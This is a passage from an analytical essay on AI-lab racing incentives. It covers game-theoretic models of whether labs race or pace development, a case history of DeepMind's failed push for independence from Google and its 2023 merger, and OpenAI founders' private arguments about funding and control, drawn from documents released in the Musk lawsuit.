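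In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and stick to it, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that can change their development speed at any moment, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety advances at its own steady rate. There is no danger while the most capable model stays within what safety can handle. Once a model goes beyond that, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

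The firms care only about profit, but they do not always race. Racing means going at full speed forever. Pacing means, roughly, that whoever leads waits for safety to catch up, and that the two then advance together no faster than safety does. Which of these is stable depends on the danger:

- When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing is not.
- In a middle range, both are equilibria.
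- When the danger is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is the rate at which that profit shrinks as its rival's capability grows. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half of top speed, the range is 0.5 to 1. Below that range, the extra growth from racing is worth the danger for both firms. Above it, a leading firm would gain by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows.

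In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows to a safe pace. If the rival keeps racing, the leader eventually has to race again and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. If the rival instead slows once it has caught up, the result is lasting safety, which both firms prefer. So a chief executive who says "we have to race because they will" may be right, but only because the rival's chief executive reasons the same way.

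Pacing is easier to sustain when safety research advances faster, when the danger is greater and when firms are more patient. It is harder when firms can hide their progress. A firm that keeps its best model secret for months can build up a lead before its rival finds out, and the rival's threat to start racing then comes too late to deter it. Outside evaluators who report on unreleased models would help rivals find out sooner.

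Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but the two results are compatible. The teams in their model choose only once, so a team that learns of a close rival can respond only by taking more risk. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a rival that stops cooperating, as long as they can see it happen.

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. A firm that stops cannot start again, so each wants the other to stop first. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it is intermediate, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria.

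Defenders of careful labs can find some support in these results. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses a disaster would cause to everyone else. Two careful labs should therefore find it easier to slow down than two careless ones. This is a reason to replace a careless lab with a careful one, but a new company usually adds to the number of competitors.

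### The philosophical case against racing

Some philosophers argue that racing is a mistake even for a selfish competitor. They write mainly about the United States and China, but much of the reasoning applies to companies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the view they oppose, which treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They then argue that two of the payoffs are too high. This table gives the payoffs to one side, and only their order is meant to matter:

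| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They assign a lower payoff to both sides racing because the dangers are greater than people who favour racing admit. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend addresses only one of these dangers. It does not by itself prevent someone from misusing an obedient AI, or a country from starting a war to stop a rival from winning the race. Racing also leaves less time to develop laws and institutions that could help.

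Racing also undermines the safety research that is supposed to justify it. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. Much safety research tests for danger, which is of little use if the developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a test comes back positive. The loss of study time is a good reply to the claim that safety research needs frontier models. A lab at the frontier sees each new model sooner, but if its presence speeds up the field, everyone has less time with each one.

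The payoff for racing alone falls because winning may not bring lasting dominance. A rival can steal a model, sabotage a data centre or stay close enough that the lead is never decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is only barely true. On the new numbers, racing does as well as holding back against a restrained rival and better against a racing one, so anyone with doubts about the rival would still race. Their case needs more support, and they offer two further considerations. The first is that holding back makes the rival less likely to race, because the rival has less to fear and there is still time for deterrence or an agreement. The second, mentioned only in passing, is that a catastrophe such as human extinction could be much worse than losing. If both sides racing is worse than losing, it makes sense to hold back even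 against a rival who is certain to race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that a country that joins an AI race could lose it, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that America should race in order to be safe, because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", meaning that the leader could use part of its lead for extra safety work. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that an American government with a lead would want to use it for safety.

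The question of whether a leader would really use its lead this way applies equally to companies, but other parts of the argument change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that countries are truly racing yet. It is harder to doubt that companies are, since they release rival models every few months. But a company that loses to another American lab has much less to fear than a country that loses to an enemy, so the zero in the table is probably too low for a company, which weakens its case for racing.

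Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, adds that even if competitors race hard, it doesn't follow that speed is good for them. She thinks going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

### If a rival will race anyway

The best reply to these arguments is that a company that holds back alone doesn't stop the race and only gives someone else the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that is certain to race regardless. They call that situation unrealistic, but many people in the industry think they are in it.

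*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formalises the reply. It assumes that the winner takes nearly everything and that a catastrophe would hit both sides regardless of who caused it. The size of the catastrophe then does not affect the decision to race, even if it would kill everyone. A RAND model of competition between countries also suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

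This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh, who find that enough danger leads selfish firms to slow down, but the two results assume different prizes. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously, so they always have something to lose. Players in a winner-takes-all race have little to protect, because coming second earns them almost nothing. AI companies today look more like Fudenberg and Koh's firms, since several of them earn billions at the same time. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to decide the whole race will find the winner-takes-all version more convincing. Even in that version, *Strategic Preemption* finds that well-designed legal liability could deter a leader from deploying an unsafe system.

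Gan's model partly supports the reply. If one of the three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%. The restrained lab does hand over the lead, because its chance of winning the prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred under Gan's formula for the contest. But the chance of catastrophe also falls, from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Most of this reduction comes from the lab no longer adding danger of its own rather than from its rivals' response.

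The labs are identical in this model too, so which one wins makes no difference to safety. If the restrained lab were much more careful than the others, some of the benefit would disappear. A defender of the necessity argument could say that all of it would, and the model neither supports that claim nor rules it out.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint. In their model, when a firm credibly commits to caution, its rivals slow down too, because they have less to fear from being overtaken. Such a commitment is hard to make credible if the company can change its policy whenever a rival pulls ahead.

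The reply is also weaker than it sounds because a company has a third option besides racing and stopping alone. It can stay in the race while pressing for a rule that binds everyone, and in Gan's model such a rule does far better than either racing or stopping alone. A leader who races only because others do should want this rule, but a selfish leader might want it too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that firms can benefit from common limits that relieve the pressure on all of them. A call for regulation is therefore weak evidence of a leader's motives.

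### The assumptions that the argument needs

The models narrow down what someone must believe to think that a careful company lowers the risk by racing. The company must be considerably safer than whoever would lead in its absence, and it must remain so under competition. Joining the race must greatly improve its chance of leading, or its influence on whoever does lead. Its rivals must already be going almost as fast as they can, so one more competitor makes little difference, and they must be unlikely to slow down if the company does. Someone who holds all these beliefs can reasonably support joining, but someone who doubts the first has little reason to, even if they accept the rest.

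No model can show that any of this is true. Gan had to assume how fast labs race before calculating anything else, and nobody has measured how much safer one lab is than another.

A model also can't show what leaders believe. The labs in Gan's model care only about their own earnings, and they put half their compute into capability research. A lab that cared only about safety might do the same if it were convinced that its rivals would never slow down.

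## Case history: DeepMind's failed bid for independence and its merger into Google

For years after Google bought DeepMind, its founders held that no single company should control the technology they hoped to build, and they tried to win independence from Google. In April 2023 one of them, Demis Hassabis, told staff that their work towards AGI called for a merger with Google's own AI researchers. A formal model can't explain a change like this, so this section describes what Hassabis knew, and what he could get, when he took each position.

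### The sale to Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about £400 million. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours for *The Infinity Machine* (2026), says DeepMind was struggling to pay for its ambitions. Peter Thiel, an important early investor, had decided by late 2012 not to invest more, and Hassabis disliked how much time he had to spend raising money. Google could promise him the computing power he needed. Facebook offered a higher price, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

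That refusal is fairly good evidence that Hassabis cared about more than the price, but not that he cared mainly about safety, since a scientist who wanted the best-equipped lab would have made the same choice.

Hodson gives a different account in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 investigation for 1843 magazine that draws on 25 mostly anonymous sources. Hodson reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. The plan might well have failed, since his previous games studio had closed in 2005 after several flops. But if Hodson is right, DeepMind could have carried on without Google, only more slowly. The sale would then have been necessary for faster progress rather than for survival, and it is much harder to show that the mission depended on faster progress than that it depended on DeepMind surviving.

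After the sale, DeepMind was to operate as a separate entity with access to Google's money and computers. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had also signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever that might exist. Another source said that all three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

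The founders accepted that they needed a rich owner but tried to limit what the owner was buying. Their position was weak because they needed Google's money immediately, while the agreement covered a technology that DeepMind had not yet built. Until somebody decided that a system counted as AGI, the founders had little to enforce.

### The meeting at SpaceX

A DeepMind safety board met in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to Mallaby, Hassabis hoped to bring the best AI researchers into a single team, like the Manhattan Project. The idea has some merit, because in most of the formal models fewer competitors means more caution. But it could work only if everyone who could start a competing lab trusted DeepMind and its owner.

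Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself, and he often spoke of his fear that a big corporation would control AI. He and the investor Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at the meeting. By December Musk was co-chair of OpenAI, a new rival that Hoffman helped to fund. In Mallaby's account, Hassabis was angry because he thought they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

The meeting failed partly because of who was there. Useful outside overseers had to understand AI and be independent of Google, and in 2015 some of the people who qualified were also rich and worried enough to back a lab of their own. DeepMind had no way to stop them. Hassabis had good reason to remember this as a betrayal, though Musk could reply that an advisory board did nothing about his main worry, Google's ownership of DeepMind. DeepMind's founders soon came to share that worry.

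### Project Mario

In 2016 the founders began negotiating with Google for a more independent structure, an effort Mallaby refers to as Project Mario. They would have had little reason to negotiate again if the earlier agreement had given them as much control over AGI as Hodson's source believed.

DeepMind's founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three from outside. To win a disputed vote, either side would have needed at least two of the outside members. The founders were therefore asking Google to give up some control and offering to give up some themselves, whereas people who simply wanted power would have asked for a majority. How well the board would have protected anyone else depends on who chose the outside members.

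The founders also had to find a legal form for the new company. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that listed a partial spinout and a structure used by nonprofit groups among the options. The nonprofit option is better evidence of the founders' sincerity. A spinout might have given them shares in a valuable new company, but someone mainly after money would have had no reason to suggest a nonprofit, which offered no such reward.

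An independent DeepMind would also have needed income, which Mallaby says the founders hoped to earn from ventures in health care and financial trading. DeepMind Health, which Suleyman led from February 2016, built an app called Streams to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. DeepMind would earn a fee for it that depended on performance. By the end of 2017, Suleyman had agreements with four large groups of NHS hospitals.

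The founders presented their case to Alphabet's board in 2018. That November, Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that it would absorb DeepMind Health. The partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to Hodson. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind now said that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The founders had still lost a business that was supposed to help DeepMind support itself financially.

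The episode also tested another oversight body, the independent panel Suleyman had set up to review DeepMind's health work. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than real oversight. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and said that members could speak more openly than company directors can. Members could criticise DeepMind in public, but they could not stop Google from taking over the project.

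Google ended the independence talks in late April 2021, according to the Journal. Hassabis told the staff on a video call that the talks were over and that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The founders had wanted a board on which Alphabet held a third of the seats.

The Journal published its report within weeks, while Mallaby's book appeared ten years after the talks began, when everyone involved knew how they had ended. Both describe founders who sought a more independent structure and an owner who refused it, so the main events are in little doubt. The founders' and owner's motives are less certain, because most of the evidence about them comes from the founders and the people around them.

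### What the accounts say about bargaining power

Google's objection was financial. It had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, and the proposed structures would have left it funding a company it no longer fully controlled. DeepMind's filings with the British companies register indicate how unequal the two sides were. BusinessLIVE's *Google’s DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020) and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* covered the filings at the time, and the most recent figures below come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024.

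| Year | Result | How DeepMind depended on its owner |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Loss of £282 million | It billed Alphabet companies £54 million and spent £200 million on staff alone |
| 2019 | Loss of £476.6 million | Google waived a £1.1 billion loan |
| 2020 | Profit of £43.8 million, its first | It sold only to Google companies |
| 2024 | Profit of £174 million | Other Alphabet companies supplied all £1,325 million of its revenue and employed its whole workforce |

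In 2019 DeepMind lost more than Google had paid to buy it, and during the talks Google wrote off a debt that DeepMind had no obvious way to repay. DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but only because Alphabet companies paid enough for its services, so the profit did not make it any more independent.

By 2024 DeepMind would have had very little to take with it if it had left Google. Neither of its two registered directors was a founder, and Google had promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months. These later accounts can't explain why Google refused it independence in 2021, but the earlier ones explain much of the decision.

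A lab that takes an owner's money because its mission needs it may no longer be able to insist on the conditions meant to protect that mission. Supporters of the necessity argument tend to omit this risk. DeepMind's founders saw it and wrote a contract to guard against it, but they still lost their health business and did not get the board they wanted.

### The April 2023 message

Two years after the refusal, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. In a message to staff that Google DeepMind published, Hassabis wrote that progress in AI was exponential and that AI, and ultimately AGI, could bring about one of the greatest transformations in history. "That's why", he continued, the two groups were joining forces.

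The rest of the message does not explain why the importance of AGI justified a merger with Google. That importance had also been the founders' reason for wanting to keep AGI out of any one company's hands, and the reason was stronger if AGI was now closer. Hassabis needed a further premise, such as that only a merged lab could build AGI safely, or that Google's control no longer worried him.

His reasons for the merger are mostly speed and resources. He says it would unite talented people with Google's "computing power, infrastructure and resources", simplify decisions and let them "get to that future faster". It would also give them the chance to deliver products that improve billions of lives. He writes that AI should be built "safely and responsibly" and that the lab will work in "a bold and responsible way", but his case for the merger doesn't depend on either statement, and he does not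 explain why arriving sooner would be safer.

He doesn't mention ChatGPT, OpenAI or any other competitor. He also doesn't mention the attempt to leave Google, or the ethics board he told staff about in 2021. He announces a new Scientific Board in the message, but it will oversee the progress and direction of research.

*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business. About five months after the release, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had "parked the tanks on the lawn".

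The reason Hassabis gave his staff for the merger matters because it was better suited to people who had joined for the mission, some of whom felt closer to him than to Google, than the need to catch up with OpenAI, which was a reason for Google's shareholders. It would be unfair to make too much of his silence about that need, since everyone at DeepMind knew about ChatGPT and chief executives seldom announce a merger by saying that they are losing.

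The reason Hassabis gave also can't be the whole explanation. He had believed in the promise of AGI since he founded DeepMind, including in 2021, when he was still trying to loosen Google's hold on the company, so something else must have changed.

### Why the argument changed

Hassabis may have learned that DeepMind needed far more computing power than it had expected. The lab had underestimated how much it could achieve by training larger models on more data, and it fell behind for a while as a result. ChatGPT then showed that enormous numbers of people would use such models. A lab that needs so much computing power has a better reason to stay close to a company that owns a great deal of it, and splitting that power between two research groups under one owner looks wasteful in a race.

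New facts of this kind could justify merging the research, but they do not resolve the older worry about who would control the result. If evidence had changed Hassabis's mind, one would expect him to say whether he still had that worry, at least to people who had heard him express it. He did not say so in the message, though he may have in private.

Hassabis compromised much more on control than on his idea of how to build AGI. He had long wanted the best researchers on one team, and the merger gave him a larger team.

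The second possibility is that Hassabis had lost the power to get anything else. Hodson wrote in 2019 that staff loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, his only shareholder, because it did not want to lose DeepMind's researchers to Facebook or Apple. But that power depended on a believable threat to leave, and leaving was expensive. Anthropic's founders did leave their employer, and they announced their first $124 million within weeks of Google's refusal. That would have paid DeepMind's staff for little more than two months at their 2019 cost of £473 million a year.

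If this explanation is right, Hassabis should have been less happy in private than in the message, where he called himself "thrilled". Some evidence suggests he was. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger*, which relays a report in The Information, he had considered leaving Google before the merger and was frustrated by the company's focus on commercialising AI. The report comes from unnamed insiders, so it deserves some caution.

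Hassabis was frustrated, so he evidently had not talked himself into the new position. A leader who had would no longer feel drawn to the old one. He may have come to accept it gradually afterwards, but there is little evidence for that. If he did persuade himself of something convenient, it may have been much earlier, in 2013, when he had to believe that DeepMind could take Google's money without eventually having to follow its orders.

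The best explanation is that DeepMind stopped demanding independence because it had lost bargaining power, and that the merger came when it did because of ChatGPT. Both explanations are compatible with a sincere belief in the mission. But Hassabis gave his staff a different reason, which makes his message look rhetorical in at least one respect. Google would very probably have merged the labs even if he had doubted that the merger would help AGI go well.

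This reading depends a good deal on what participants remembered or chose to tell. A founder who lost a long fight with his owner has an obvious motive to remember fighting for a principle, and a biographer with generous access hears that version most often. The financial accounts and the 2023 message are firmer evidence because nobody could adjust them later. They establish that DeepMind depended on Google and that the public argument changed, but not what Hassabis believed at each point. One company also can't show how often this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic raised money without selling the whole company, so their founders kept leverage that DeepMind's founders had given up in 2014.

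### After the merger

The merger helped Google catch up for a time. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025 and pushed OpenAI into a "code red" of its own. By August 2026 Google had fallen behind again, and its next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks "because it is a race".

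Fortune (2026) reports that the lab had also become more tightly organised around improving and selling Gemini, and that some researchers thought this was displacing the open-ended science that had drawn them there. DeepMind's stated mission also shifted away from science. In its accounts for 2022, DeepMind said that it aimed to "solve intelligence to advance science and benefit humanity". Two years later the aim was to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity and improve billions of people's lives". The new wording dropped science and included the merger message's reference to billions of people. It also added "responsibly", so the change was not simply a retreat from safety.

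Some restrictions on DeepMind's researchers predate the merger. By 2019, some researchers were complaining to Hodson that they needed layers of internal approval to submit a paper. DeepMind's reason then was that it did not want to frighten the public with the prospect of AGI. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes a broader limit on what staff may say, a clause in researchers' contracts that bars them for life from disparaging the company. This makes their statements poor evidence of whether their leaders mean what they say. The company began looking at how to amend the clause after a former researcher, Sofia Liguori, made it public.

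In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab day to day and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Three engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to California and cost the lab some of its independence. Google disputed this, saying the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu assured staff that the mission "does not change", then told them to work with "absolute intention and velocity".

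On the same day, news broke that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation with Google as an investor. Dean said the company might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests". DeepMind's founders had asked for a similar arrangement, a separate company with a public purpose and Google's money. Google could agree to it in 2026 without giving up a lab it already owned, which fits the view that the earlier dispute was about control.

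The founders had also drafted rules to keep DeepMind's technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. Google made a similar pledge in 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that commitment from its AI principles in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the US defence department run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

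Over 580 people at Google, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned in June after months of trying to change the policy from inside, including by seeking Dean's help. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words". Other AI companies signed similar agreements, so Google's ownership is not the only possible cause. But an independent board with outside members would at least have been a place to raise the objection before the company signed.

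Some of the London staff turned to unions instead, and in May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two of them. Google declined but offered talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles such disputes, for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that about 1,000 people would qualify, while Steinhorn gives the figure as 1,200. Google says it has listened to both supporters and opponents of unionising and acted in good faith.

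The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, for example on technology that would let an army automate killing. According to the employees Steinhorn interviewed, the company's legal position is that a union may bargain over pay and holidays but not over which contracts Google accepts. DeepMind's founders had earlier sought a say over how their technology was used, first by contract and then through a new board. Their power came mainly from the loyalty of the staff, some of whom are now trying to use that power for themselves.

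Hassabis, who once hoped for outside control of DeepMind, now hopes for it across the whole industry. In July 2026 he proposed a US-led standards body, funded by AI labs and modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Constantin (2026), in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*, explains that the body would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if they became too dangerous. The proposal is some evidence against self-persuasion, because it means he still does not think a lab's owner should have the last word.

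He is much less keen on legislation. According to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language account of an interview with the Wall Street Journal that October, Hassabis expects AGI within two or three years but thinks it a mistake to regulate something that people do not yet fully understand, because bad rules do more harm than none. He can consistently hold both views if an industry-funded body is likely to learn faster than a legislature, though the labs would also find such a body easier to accept. A coordinated slowdown would spare Google from falling behind alone, and Hassabis did not in either case commit the company to slowing down if the others refuse.

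## Internal documents and sworn testimony: OpenAI's case for raising capital

Like DeepMind's founders, OpenAI's needed to pay for AGI without giving their funders control of it. Much more is known about their private arguments over this, because Elon Musk sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. The lawsuit made public emails, text messages and Brockman's private notes, most of them years old.

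### What the two sides chose to publish

The founders' emails went to only a few people, though many went to Musk, a major donor whom the others wanted to keep. Brockman wrote his notes for himself, which makes them better evidence of what he thought.

The lawyers on each side also picked the excerpts that helped them. Sam Brunson, a law professor, told Fortune (2026) that a donor who dislikes how a charity spends his money can usually only stop giving, unless somebody lied to him when he gave. Musk's lawyers therefore needed passages that looked dishonest. In one filing they quoted Musk insisting on a call that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes from that call, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into a "B-corp or C-corp", both kinds of for-profit company.

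OpenAI was selective too, as its post leaves out the most damaging line in Brockman's notes, in which he asked himself how he could make a billion dollars. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online compilation, arranges the emails from both sides by date, making it easier to see what the founders wrote before and after each decision.

### Google, recruits and computing power

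In his May 2015 email about building AI before Google did, Altman also suggested a nonprofit whose staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works", so the plan combined a public purpose with private rewards from the beginning.

The founders also considered how the purpose would sound to recruits. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound "hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. Donors eventually gave $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk. Three days before the launch, he told Altman that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". The launch statement could still have been sincere, since a real mission can also help attract recruits.

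The private reasons differed more from the public ones on openness. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as AI came closer, because someone unscrupulous might use it to build an unsafe system. He added that sharing everything was still right in the short term "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact checker, saying that giving away all of OpenAI's research might not be the best approach in the longer term. He gave the safety reason but didn't mention recruiting.

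The case for raising billions came later, and it fairly clearly began when Sutskever changed his mind about the importance of computing power. In February 2016 he told Musk that the field mainly lacked ideas and that large clusters of computers "play a less important role". By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. He had learned this partly from OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2, where every experiment used more than a thousand processor cores. In July he wrote that OpenAI needed the best AI results every year, about eight times as many graphics chips, and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. The next day, Brockman and Musk met and discussed whether a nonprofit was still the right structure.

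These emails are the best evidence that the argument for capital was sincere. Sutskever changed his mind because of what he saw in experiments, and the talks about a for-profit followed. He was asking a donor for more money, but it is hard to believe he invented the need for it.

He did not explain why OpenAI had to have the best results every year. He assumed that building safe AGI meant staying ahead of Google, and much of the cost followed from that assumption. The leaders' estimates of how much they needed also varied a good deal with the period they had in mind:

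| Date | What they thought they needed | Who heard it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Up to $18 million for chips over the next year, and under $10 billion in hardware to reach AGI | Musk and Brockman |
| November 2017 | At most $150 million for 2018, when more money "wouldn't make us move faster" | Nobody (Brockman's notes) |
| December 2018 | Nothing urgent, because OpenAI had enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth" | Musk |
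| March 2019 | Billions of dollars in the coming years | The public |
| May 2025 | Hundreds of billions of dollars, and perhaps eventually trillions | Staff and the public |

OpenAI was therefore not about to run out of money when it created its for-profit arm in March 2019. It needed the new structure to grow much faster than its existing funds allowed. Its leaders may have been right to plan ahead, but their situation differed from that of DeepMind, which may have needed its sale to Google to survive.

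### Who would own the company

By the summer of 2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI should have a for-profit, but they then disagreed about who would control it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold between 50% and 60% of the shares, and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". In September he had his wealth manager register a public benefit corporation for the purpose. According to OpenAI (2024), *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, he said on a call that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

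Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted Musk's terms. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship", and that the deal would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. They also admitted that the thought of "financial return 2-3 years down the line" had been driving their decisions. They had not pressed Musk on control because they thought their equity was good enough.

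The admission is a rare first-hand account of how self-persuasion can begin without a false belief. Brockman and Sutskever had stopped asking a question central to their mission because that made it easier to accept a deal that would make them rich. They then noticed this and said so. Musk replied within ten minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay, because otherwise he was a fool "providing free funding for you to create a startup".

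In his private notes that month, Brockman put more weight on money. He wrote "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) reports that he thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". He could sincerely believe that no one person should control AGI and also want a better deal for himself. But someone who read only the email, in which he and Sutskever said they were happy to give up their equity, would underestimate how much money mattered to him.

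OpenAI also had an alternative to a for-profit. According to notes by Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever thought they could raise hundreds of millions of dollars in donations if they made a serious effort. Altman was sure only of tens of millions, though he mentioned a donor who disliked the for-profit plan and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI dropped it. These amounts were far below $10 billion, but they would have covered what Brockman thought OpenAI could use in 2018.

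On 6 November 2017 the founders discussed OpenAI's structure again. Altman said he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be motivated, and that if they would not be happy with a nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp". His reason in that conversation was to keep two colleagues rather than to buy computers. Sutskever said he had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with a nonprofit. After breakfast with Sutskever, Brockman concluded that "we truly want the b-corp".

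Musk's lawyers emphasized what Brockman wrote next. He wrote that they could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". According to Fortune, Brockman and Altman had assured Musk at a meeting that day that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. OpenAI replies that Musk had asked them to commit to the nonprofit on his terms, that they never accepted, and that nobody lied to him.

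The full notes make Brockman look better than the snippets do. He was trying to avoid making a promise he might break, which is unusual for someone planning a fraud. But he also predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and OpenAI's commentary does not really explain that sentence.

In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman replied that evening with a plan to expand. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and said that, to keep it, OpenAI must "try our best to remain a non-profit". In the same email he reported that people had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing, and that Altman was working on a new way to raise funds. Brockman was writing to a donor who had just threatened to leave, and he treated OpenAI's moral standing as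 useful to the organization, though he may also have meant what he said about humanity. Musk had treated it the same way the previous September, when he said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground on the way to a for-profit.

Musk argued that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla, his car company. He was endorsing an email from Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla and proposed using it as a "cash cow". Karpathy also warned that if OpenAI became a for-profit, building a product would take attention away from research and investors might push it in the wrong directions. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

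### The capped-profit company

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, to raise billions for the mission. The nonprofit's board controlled it. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. A year earlier, Altman had been considering a cap of 50 times for a few large corporate investors.

The cap limited investors' returns to a multiple of what they invested, so the total payout could still grow as OpenAI raised more. OpenAI expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites a 2021 remark by Altman that the cap was in "single digits now". But a $10 billion investment capped at five times could pay out $50 billion, while a $100 million investment capped at 100 times could pay out only $10 billion. The cap would have left most of the money to the nonprofit only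 if OpenAI became extraordinarily valuable, as its founders expected.

Investors and employees also signed agreements that OpenAI's duty to its Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. Only a minority of directors could hold shares, and those directors could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These terms are better evidence of sincerity than the announcement, because they made the shares less attractive to the investors OpenAI needed.

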